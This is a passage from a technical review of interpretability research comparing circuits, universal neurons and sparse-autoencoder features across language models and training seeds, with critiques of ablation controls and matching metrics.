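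Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks, because these heads ranked first in three of OLMoE's four tasks. In the later-year task, however, they lead by only about one point of accuracy, and the task heads have a slightly larger effect on the logits. The proposal therefore rests on two clear cases, both from the same model.

Xu's study is a single-author preprint. It examines only one model from each training pipeline, so it can't separate the effects of architecture or data from those of the seed, as Xu acknowledges. In Xu's earlier work with a 51-million-parameter model, which heads became induction heads varied with the seed, but no one has tested whether the most important type of head also varies. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that ablation effects differ between models, but not that each pipeline has its own characteristic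 circuit.

### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Xu left GPT-2 small out of the ablations, saying it fails the task. In Xu's test, its top prediction was the correct name in only 13% of prompts, and it favoured the correct name over the subject in 57%. The second figure contradicts the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. In a separate check, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name, and GPT-2 small still succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

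GPT-2 small can therefore almost certainly do the task, and the gap more likely comes from something about Xu's prompts. Xu chose names that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but did not apply this condition to GPT-2, which splits text differently. This may or may not explain the gap. The omission is unfortunate either way, because GPT-2 small is the one model in which researchers already knew the circuit, so it was the natural place to test whether Xu's procedure could recover it.

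Wording can make a large difference even to a model that generally succeeds. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on prompts about eight objects that earlier work had treated as interchangeable, including a drink, a book and the keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" but on only 19 of the other 255. A sparse autoencoder latent labelled "cryptographic keys" was strongly active on the prompts about keys, but it did not explain the failures, since removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%.

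### Different versions of one task

If changing one object can affect the answer so much, a single circuit may not describe the whole task even within one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using seven versions of IOI that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter, including one with three people instead of two. They found a separate circuit for each version, then checked whether it could replace the circuit for a related version without a loss larger than the expected noise.

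They compared seven pairs of versions in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In 3 of the 21 comparisons, none of them in GPT-2 small, each version's circuit worked for the other version. In 14, only one of the two circuits did. These 14 cases are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. The remaining 4, where neither circuit worked for the other version, are better evidence of different mechanisms.

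Standard methods can hide this variety. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and tracking which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama. On their scale, 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour and 0 means it does no better than no circuit. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found using addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but −0.17 on the boxes. A high score for "the IOI circuit" could likewise come from a combination of mechanisms that the model uses for different sentences.

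Circuits can also look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found differently connected copying circuits in five Pythia models, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different circuits. But in all the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. This is a good reason to prefer testing whether one circuit can do the work of another, as Rai and colleagues did, over comparing circuit diagrams.

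### Consistent across examples, shared across tasks

A circuit may also recur across examples because the model needs the same components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on IOI, addition, Boolean logic and three kinds of multiple-choice question. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

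They did this once with attention heads and whole layers of neurons as the components, and once with individual neurons. Their consistency score is the share of each example's components that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. To measure specificity, they took the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy it lost when they removed the other tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition fell 60 points when they removed the addition circuit, and an average of 59 points when they removed the others, the gap would be one point.

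| Components | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole neuron layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers are very consistent across examples of a task, but removing the circuit for one task reduces performance on other tasks about as much. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, though few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Indirect object identification (IOI) is an exception to this specificity, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged.

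A matched random control does not detect this lack of specificity. For IOI, removing the circuit of heads and layers did more harm than removing a random set of similar components, which shows that the circuit matters to the model but not that it matters to IOI in particular. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 14 whole layers of neurons and three heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text.

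This does not overturn the account of GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues traced what particular heads passed to one another, while Li and Subramani relied on automated selection. The choice of automated method also matters. For the same task, two methods found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components, while one of those methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%. Some of the agreement that a study reports between circuits in different models may therefore come from the method or from components that every task requires.

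### Which level recurs

The behaviour recurs most widely. GPT-2 small, the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, OLMo and OLMoE all strongly favour the right name on ordinary IOI prompts. The algorithm recurs across Pythia sizes and through training, and much of it matches GPT-2 small. We don't yet know whether OLMo and OLMoE follow the same steps, because Xu measured the effects of removing groups of heads but didn't trace the connections between them. The types of head also recur, at least as attention patterns, but the individual heads in each role can change even as one model trains.

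Ablation effects belong to a much lower level than the algorithm, because they depend on which heads are removed from a particular model and what the remaining heads can do. Name movers could therefore carry out the last step of the algorithm in GPT-2 small and still seem dispensable when Wang and colleagues removed them. Tigges and colleagues and Xu could also both be right about Pythia, since a model can keep the same algorithm while the performance it loses without any one type of head varies with the backup heads available.

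Choosing between two names in an artificial sentence has little practical significance, but a related task has more. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has given for someone, such as "they" for a technician. A model might retrieve the stated pronoun, repeat the most recent one or rely on a stereotype about the occupation. They swapped parts of the activations between sentences and found signs of all three mechanisms in each of the six models they searched. They could control the answer most reliably through the stated pronoun in one version of OLMo (94% success) and through the stereotype in Qwen2.5 7B (84%).

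These rates measure how well the researchers could change an answer, not how much the model normally relies on each mechanism. The activations that carried the stated pronoun also overlapped considerably with those that carried the stereotype. A developer who found the stereotype mechanism in every model would still not know how often it determines the pronoun in any one of them.

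## Neurons shared by separately trained GPT-2 models

Studies of induction heads and of the indirect-object circuit start with a known mechanism and look for it in other models. Gurnee and colleagues instead compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another and kept those that matched, without looking for a particular mechanism. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed.

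### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of varied text through the models and recorded every neuron's activations. They correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the other four and kept the highest value. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship.

With tens of thousands of candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will find a fairly good match somewhere, so the researchers needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which works roughly like a rotation and turns the neurons into random mixtures of one another. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons. If individual neurons had no special status, a mixture should match as well as a real neuron does. The excess correlation of neuron i is the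 difference between the two, averaged over the four other models m:

excess(i) = ¼ Σₘ [max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, mixtures of m)]

Here ρ is the correlation. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other models have correlations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.81, and its best matches among the mixtures have correlations of 0.30, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.26. The averages are 0.86 and 0.29, so the excess is 0.57. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this cut-off was arbitrary. A neuron with an average best match of 0.70 and the same baseline would have an excess of 0.41, so it would not be universal.

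Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Neurons that passed usually had a counterpart in all four of the other models, since the correlation with their best match was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. The counterparts also tended to be at a similar depth.

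### What the universal neurons respond to

The researchers inspected many of these neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as one for whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variation in each neuron's activation each test explained. Most of the neurons they examined fell into a few families.

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
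| Alphabet | One letter, and less strongly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | A grammatical feature, such as a plural or a negation |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada |

Unigram neurons were the most common type and occurred mainly in the first two layers. They seem to extend the list of numbers that the model already receives to identify each token. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one alphabet neuron passed the threshold. Many universal neurons also had near duplicates in the same model. These duplicates may respond differently to rarer inputs or average out one another's errors.

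Universal neurons are active less often than others in the same layer and have larger weights. Because training penalised large weights, Gurnee and colleagues took the larger weights as a sign of importance. But when they examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium, most were "relatively uninteresting" and responded mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text. This shows that large weights are a poor guide to which neurons are worth studying, but it does not refute the inference about importance, since a neuron can be uninteresting to interpret and still matter to the model.

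### Neurons defined by their effects

One of the neurons with the largest weights was more puzzling. It was in the last layer, where it could affect only the final prediction, yet it had almost no direct effect on any token's score. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it controls the model's confidence. GPT-2 computes the scores from a list of numbers that it first rescales to a standard spread. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that no token's score depends on, the rescaling shrinks everything else, including the scores. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores keeps their order but changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the prediction has higher entropy, meaning that the probability is spread more evenly.

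To test this, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at increasing values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A second neuron, whose output pointed in nearly the opposite direction, lowered entropy. The researchers found a similar pair in GPT-2 small. In some cases, however, a higher activation reduced entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated than they proposed.

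Other neurons appear to switch off attention heads by making them attend to the beginning of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. When the researchers deleted one such neuron's contribution to a head, the head attended less to the beginning and its output grew.

A larger group of neurons raises or lowers the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise these scores become more common after the first half of the layers, and neurons that lower them outnumber them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show a similar pattern. The researchers identified these roles from output weights rather than by matching activations, so a role can recur in every model even if no particular neuron has a counterpart.

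### What happens without them

None of this establishes that universal neurons matter more than the rest. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by removing them. They used checkpoints of five GPT-2 small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, and computed excess correlations over 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons they classed as universal.

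| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The number of universal neurons depends much more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were.

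These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. A neuron with an excess of 0.6 in one model and 0.4 in the other three averages 0.45, so it would fail the earlier test but count as universal for one of their pairs.

They set the output of every universal neuron to zero and measured the increase in loss. They also measured the KL divergence, which compares the predictions before and after:

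KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability the model gives token x before the ablation, and Q(x) is the probability it gives x afterward. The divergence is 0 if the predictions don't change. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablation changed these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be 0.23.

Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal neurons produced "minimal change". They concluded that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. If they are right, this would be the most direct support so far for the argument that recurring mechanisms matter more causally, since it compares shared and unshared parts of the same network.

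### Problems with the control

The control neurons were not matched to the universal ones. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so the comparison at the last checkpoint is between roughly 2,100 universal neurons and 34,800 others. Given what Gurnee and colleagues found, the two groups probably also differ in how often they are active, how large their weights are and how they are distributed across the layers.

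Removing the non-universal neurons would normally do more harm than removing the universal ones, because there are sixteen times as many, so the small effect of this control is hard to believe. GPT-2 small would have to lose 94% of its neurons in every layer, with no further training, and predict text almost as well as before. Each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so zeroing the non-universal neurons disables about 53 million weights. In Saldaña Ulloa's experiments on models of similar size, removing a single layer of neurons was enough to damage copying.

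The remaining neurons and the attention heads may carry nearly all the computation. The control group of zeroed neurons may also have been smaller than the description suggests, which would make the small effect unsurprising. Or the change may be small only compared with the very large effect of removing the universal neurons. Zeroing a random 94% of neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If that ruined the predictions and zeroing the non-universal neurons did not, the universal neurons would have to matter more than a random set of the same size.

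A separate experiment should compare universal neurons with non-universal neurons from the same layer that have similar weights and activation frequencies. For example, if the first layer had 300 universal neurons, the control would include 300 matched non-universal neurons from that layer. Any remaining difference in importance would be better evidence that universality itself predicts importance. Without this control, the result may only show that neurons with large weights matter more, whether or not other models share them.

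Nandan and colleagues controlled for only one factor, layer, and only partly. When they repeated the ablations one layer at a time, universal neurons still had larger effects than non-universal neurons in the same layer, so their location does not fully explain the overall result. But removing universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in any deeper layer. Many first-layer neurons probably help identify the current token, and errors there spread through the network because every later layer depends on that information.

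The first layer may therefore account for most of the total effect, but the separate results don't show its exact share, because the effects of removing different layers may not sum to the total. Zeroing all the universal neurons except those in the first layer would show how much of the effect remains.

Even with a perfect control, the experiment would establish only causal significance, because loss on general text is a poor measure of whether a model is honest or safe.

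### Whether the share falls as models grow

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons may be rarer in larger models, since GPT-2 medium had a smaller share than GPT-2 small. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a rising rotation baseline could produce the same pattern. For example, a typical neuron in the small model might have a best match of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.25, for an excess of 0.55. In the medium model, the best match might rise to 0.82 and the baseline to 0.35, which would reduce the excess to 0.47. The typical neuron would then no longer count as universal, even though its best match is slightly better.

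Shi and colleagues recommend a baseline that stays fixed across sizes, but they do not show that the baseline did grow in this way. One of the original results also suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, but its best matches and its baselines are distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small is the exception, and its higher share might come from its particular training runs. Two sizes of GPT-2 are too few to establish a trend.

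Dravid and colleagues provide broader evidence for a decline, though they did not subtract a rotation baseline. They matched neurons between language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same mutual-best-match rule as in their vision study. The exponent was in the same range as for the vision models, so the matched share again fell as models grew. Allowing looser matches increased the number of matches but changed the exponent little.

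In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons responded more often to specialised material such as code and mathematics. One picked out JavaScript from a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on the code each neuron had selected. Training on the matched neuron's selection worked nearly as well as training on the true JavaScript files. This makes the neuron useful as a filter, but the experiment compared only one neuron of each kind and did not test whether Pythia itself depends on the matched neuron.

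### Rarity and the choice of unit

If only 1% to 5% of neurons have counterparts in a model trained from another seed, either most of the computation differs between models or the models share it in a form that comparing individual neurons doesn't detect. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation, and take the low percentage as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most behaviour.

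For example, suppose one model has a neuron for French and another for code, while a second model has one neuron that adds the two signals and one that subtracts them. Both pairs carry the same information. But if the signals are independent and equally variable, the French neuron's correlation with either mixed neuron is at most 0.71, so any baseline above 0.21 would bring its excess correlation below the 0.5 threshold. If a neuron mixed four signals, the highest correlation would be 0.5, and the French neuron would miss the threshold even with a small baseline.

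The neurons that raise or lower token scores also support this explanation, because they are distributed across the layers in much the same way in all five GPT-2 medium models, even though nearly 99% of neurons have no close counterpart. However, a similar overall distribution doesn't mean that the models compute each prediction in the same way. Networks trained on modular addition shared a general method but really did differ in the frequencies they used. We can't tell from counting matched neurons how much of the mismatch in GPT-2 comes from real differences like these. A better test would compare groups of neurons or directions, such as sparse-autoencoder latents, and then check whether a model's predictions stay the same when its version is replaced with another model's.

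In Nandan and colleagues' control experiment, removing all the non-universal neurons from GPT-2 small had little effect. If this result holds, most of what the model's neurons contribute is shared across seeds, and the other 94% of neurons hardly need explaining. It seems more likely that a matched replication would find that those neurons matter. In that case, most of the model's work depends on neurons that have no individual counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

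## Sparse-autoencoder features across seeds and models

Latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be a better unit for comparing models than single neurons, because an SAE can separate signals that one neuron mixes together. But an SAE is also a trained network with its own random seed. If a latent from one language model has no counterpart in another, the models may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided similar activations in different ways. It therefore helps to know how far two SAEs trained on the same model agree before comparing SAEs from different models.

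### Changing only the dictionary's seed

An SAE has encoder weights, which compute how active each latent is, and decoder weights, which hold the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that set the SAEs' starting weights.

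Latents come in no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that matches the latents in two dictionaries one-to-one and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°) each time.

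By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of neurons in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each dictionary, only about 1% would lack a match across eight others. So some latents recur in most dictionaries and others in almost none.

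Unmatched latents can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted which passages activated it with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

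Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's activations at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They then chose one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for counterparts. For latent i, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7], with N = 95.

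Here eᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in SAE k. The bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a p̂ of 0.80. Chance alone would almost never produce a match, because the activations have 768 dimensions and the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with eᵢ.

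The average p̂ was about 0.75, but most latents had a p̂ near 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Roughly half were stable (52% in one comparison and 45% in another, for the same layer and dictionary size), and 8% to 10% were unstable. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

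### Why one study reports 30% and the other 75%

The average p̂ is the expected share of latents with a counterpart in one other dictionary. It is therefore the figure to compare with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for pairs of dictionaries, and the difference is large.

Part of the difference probably comes from the definition of a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree. Two latents can add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but activate under somewhat different conditions, and they would then match only when decoder directions alone are compared. The choice of pairing algorithm matters little, since each team tried both one-to-one assignment and taking every latent's nearest neighbour, and got almost the same matches.

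The dictionaries differed too. Those for Pythia and Llama were two and eight times as large, respectively, as the main GPT-2 ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. In the later results, the effect of size is less consistent. At layer 7 of GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large had almost the same share of stable latents (43% instead of 45%), but at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the same increase raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%. Differences in training should have narrowed the gap, since the Pythia dictionaries had eight times as much training as the GPT-2 ones and both teams found that longer training increases agreement. Neither team scored the other's dictionaries by its own rule, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

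Stability also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The older method instead penalises total activation, and both teams found it more stable. The table gives results for GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures.

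| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More stable SAEs seem to be less accurate, but this tradeoff doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents and a TopK SAE with 80 each explained 90.2% of the variance, yet 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's. The choice of SAE can therefore make the same model's features look more or less reproducible.

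### What stable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether recurring latents matter more. They set chosen latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the change in next-token loss.

Removing equal numbers of stable and unstable latents would have been an unfair comparison, because stable latents are active on about 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on only 0.18%. Removing a latent that is seldom active will seldom change anything. The researchers therefore removed four unstable latents for every stable one. For example, removing 300 stable latents would delete an average of 1.3 active latents per token, while removing 1,200 unstable ones would delete 2.2. This ratio more than compensates for the difference in frequency and leaves some allowance for the stable latents' tendency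 to reach higher activations.

Even so, removing the unstable latents changed the reconstruction only slightly and the loss modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. The researchers repeated each removal with ten random selections of latents. This is better evidence that recurrence is associated with causal importance than the ablation of universal neurons in GPT-2 small, because that ablation had no matched control.

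The two groups of latents also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents often mention word fragments, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable latents include one for reflexive pronouns and another for "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions of 100 latents, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

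However, only the SAE's seed varied, while the language model stayed the same. The result therefore concerns how reliably a tool finds parts of one network, and a latent can be perfectly stable across SAE seeds without existing in any other model. The link between stability and effect also has a fairly simple explanation. SAE training penalises poor reconstruction, so almost every run learns a latent for a direction that accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Removing such a direction also does more damage because it accounts for so much of the variation. A direction that accounts for little can go to different latents in different runs with almost no increase in the loss.

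A latent that mattered only when someone asked a model for help with a crime would also barely affect average loss, whether or not other SAEs contained it.

### Different latents in the same subspace

An unstable latent might correspond to nothing in GPT-2, or it might be one of several equally good descriptions of something real. If one dictionary has three perpendicular directions, a fourth direction midway between them has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. It fails the 0.7 test even though it lies entirely in the space the three directions span. If GPT-2's activations vary throughout that space, one SAE might use the original three directions while another uses a rotated set.

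Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also approximated those of another SAE well. A classifier trained to identify the unstable latents in one SAE did almost as well on another.

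The subspace spans around 60% of the 768 dimensions, though, or about 460. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variation in any set of directions, so the agreement between SAEs is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds 60%.

In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across SAE seeds, the 80 reappeared almost every time but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although each SAE recovered much of the plane they shared. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to produce unstable latents. The researchers acknowledge that it does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

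A count of matching units can therefore understate what two dictionaries have in common, as it can with curve orientation in InceptionV1. One remedy is to pool latents from many SAEs. The researchers did this across several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction, even if removing any one of them has little effect.

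### Dictionaries that work equally well

If different sets of latents can describe the same activations, an SAE's good performance doesn't show that it has found reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using three language models and four types of SAE.

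Reconstruction was often close to the reference after 25 million tokens, and sometimes after 5 million. The smaller dictionaries also did about as well at concentrating a known concept in a single latent. Results for removing unwanted knowledge were more erratic and did not improve steadily with more data, whereas agreement between individual latents did. The table shows results for one type of TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose.

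| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Two-thirds of the latents in the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens had a recognisable partner, but almost none of those partners pointed in nearly the same direction as the latent they matched. Latents paired this way can have quite different meanings. In a similar comparison, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

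The table has no second reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from another seed, so it is hard to say how far 28.9% falls short of what is possible. The figure may also overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose had raised this concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, after its developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

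Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs converge on the same latents as their training data grows. One condition is that training finds a best possible dictionary, and another is that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, apart from their order. If the unstable latents in GPT-2 are interchangeable descriptions of one subspace, the second condition probably fails for them, and more data would not make different SAEs learn the same ones.

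### Comparing dictionaries from different language models

Two language models may have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers cannot directly compare the directions in their SAEs. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the other model's latent whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs.

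They then compared the geometry of the remaining latents using two scores. The first measures how well linear transformations can line up the two sets of decoder directions. The second measures whether the distances between latents follow the same pattern in both models. For example, it is higher if the latent for "anger" is nearer to "grief" than to "Tuesday" in both. In the most similar pair of layers they highlight from Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the first score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. The second was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Scores were highest for middle layers.

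Groups of latents with related meanings were often similar across models as well. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the first score was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. But for 21 latents about countries in two generations of Gemma, it was 0.39 against 0.17, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Lan and colleagues conclude that parts of the models' feature spaces are similar, and the comparison with random pairings shows that the correct matching matters. But the scores don't cover the 70% to 90% of pairs left out. The proportion kept also depends on the SAEs. When the researchers trained their own SAEs for small Pythia models on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, they kept only 2% to 4% of pairs. The lower distance score suggests that even the selected latents have only loosely similar arrangements.

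Those comparisons were all between transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. They matched SAE latents by correlation and reported that most features were similar in the two models. They also found a Mamba circuit that resembles a transformer's induction circuit, except that Mamba writes a token's information into its running summary one position late. So some features and at least one circuit seem to recur without a shared architecture. But latents in such comparisons match to varying degrees, and a strict cut-off can leave only a minority with a counterpart.

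### One latent in four models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four models, so they did not have to match latents afterwards. The models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, come from different developers and have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers lined up spans of text that ended at the same place in all four.

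Each of the four models has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share 32,768 latents. For each span, the method adjusts the encoders' scores for differences in scale, adds them up for every latent, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Half the time it uses only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that researchers can later apply the dictionary to one model alone. The loss penalises a decoder's errors in reconstructing its own model's activations, including when it works from another model's latents.

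The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% when each model had its own SAE. When each encoder selected latents independently, an average of 59 of its 128 were also among those the other three selected. Of the 50 places in the text where a latent was most active in each model, a median of 31.5 coincided across models, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs whose latents the researchers matched afterwards.

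A latent that responds to the same text in four models may still do different things in them. Ognev and colleagues tested this by scoring labelled latents on how they relate to a model's input and how they affect its output, then correlating the scores between models. The average correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores, so a latent's output scores in one model account for less than a quarter of the variation in another's. Scores for how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it had correlations above 0.9, but scores for how well the description predicted the effect of changing the latent had an average correlation of only 0.37.

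Increasing a shared latent's activation pushed all four models towards the same concept, and the words it made more likely overlapped across models far more than they did for mismatched latents. The exceptions were latents that detect a particular token, which never steered the output when changed. The same latent often has related effects in different models, but its effect in one model is a poor predictor of how large its effect will be in another. Ognev and colleagues call this partial functional alignment.

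### Could the text or the tool produce the agreement?

An SAE learns from a model's activations on text, and text has regularities of its own. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models. The random models' latents tended to respond to something simple, such as a single token. A random network's activations still carry information about which token it received, so an SAE may find a latent for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing.

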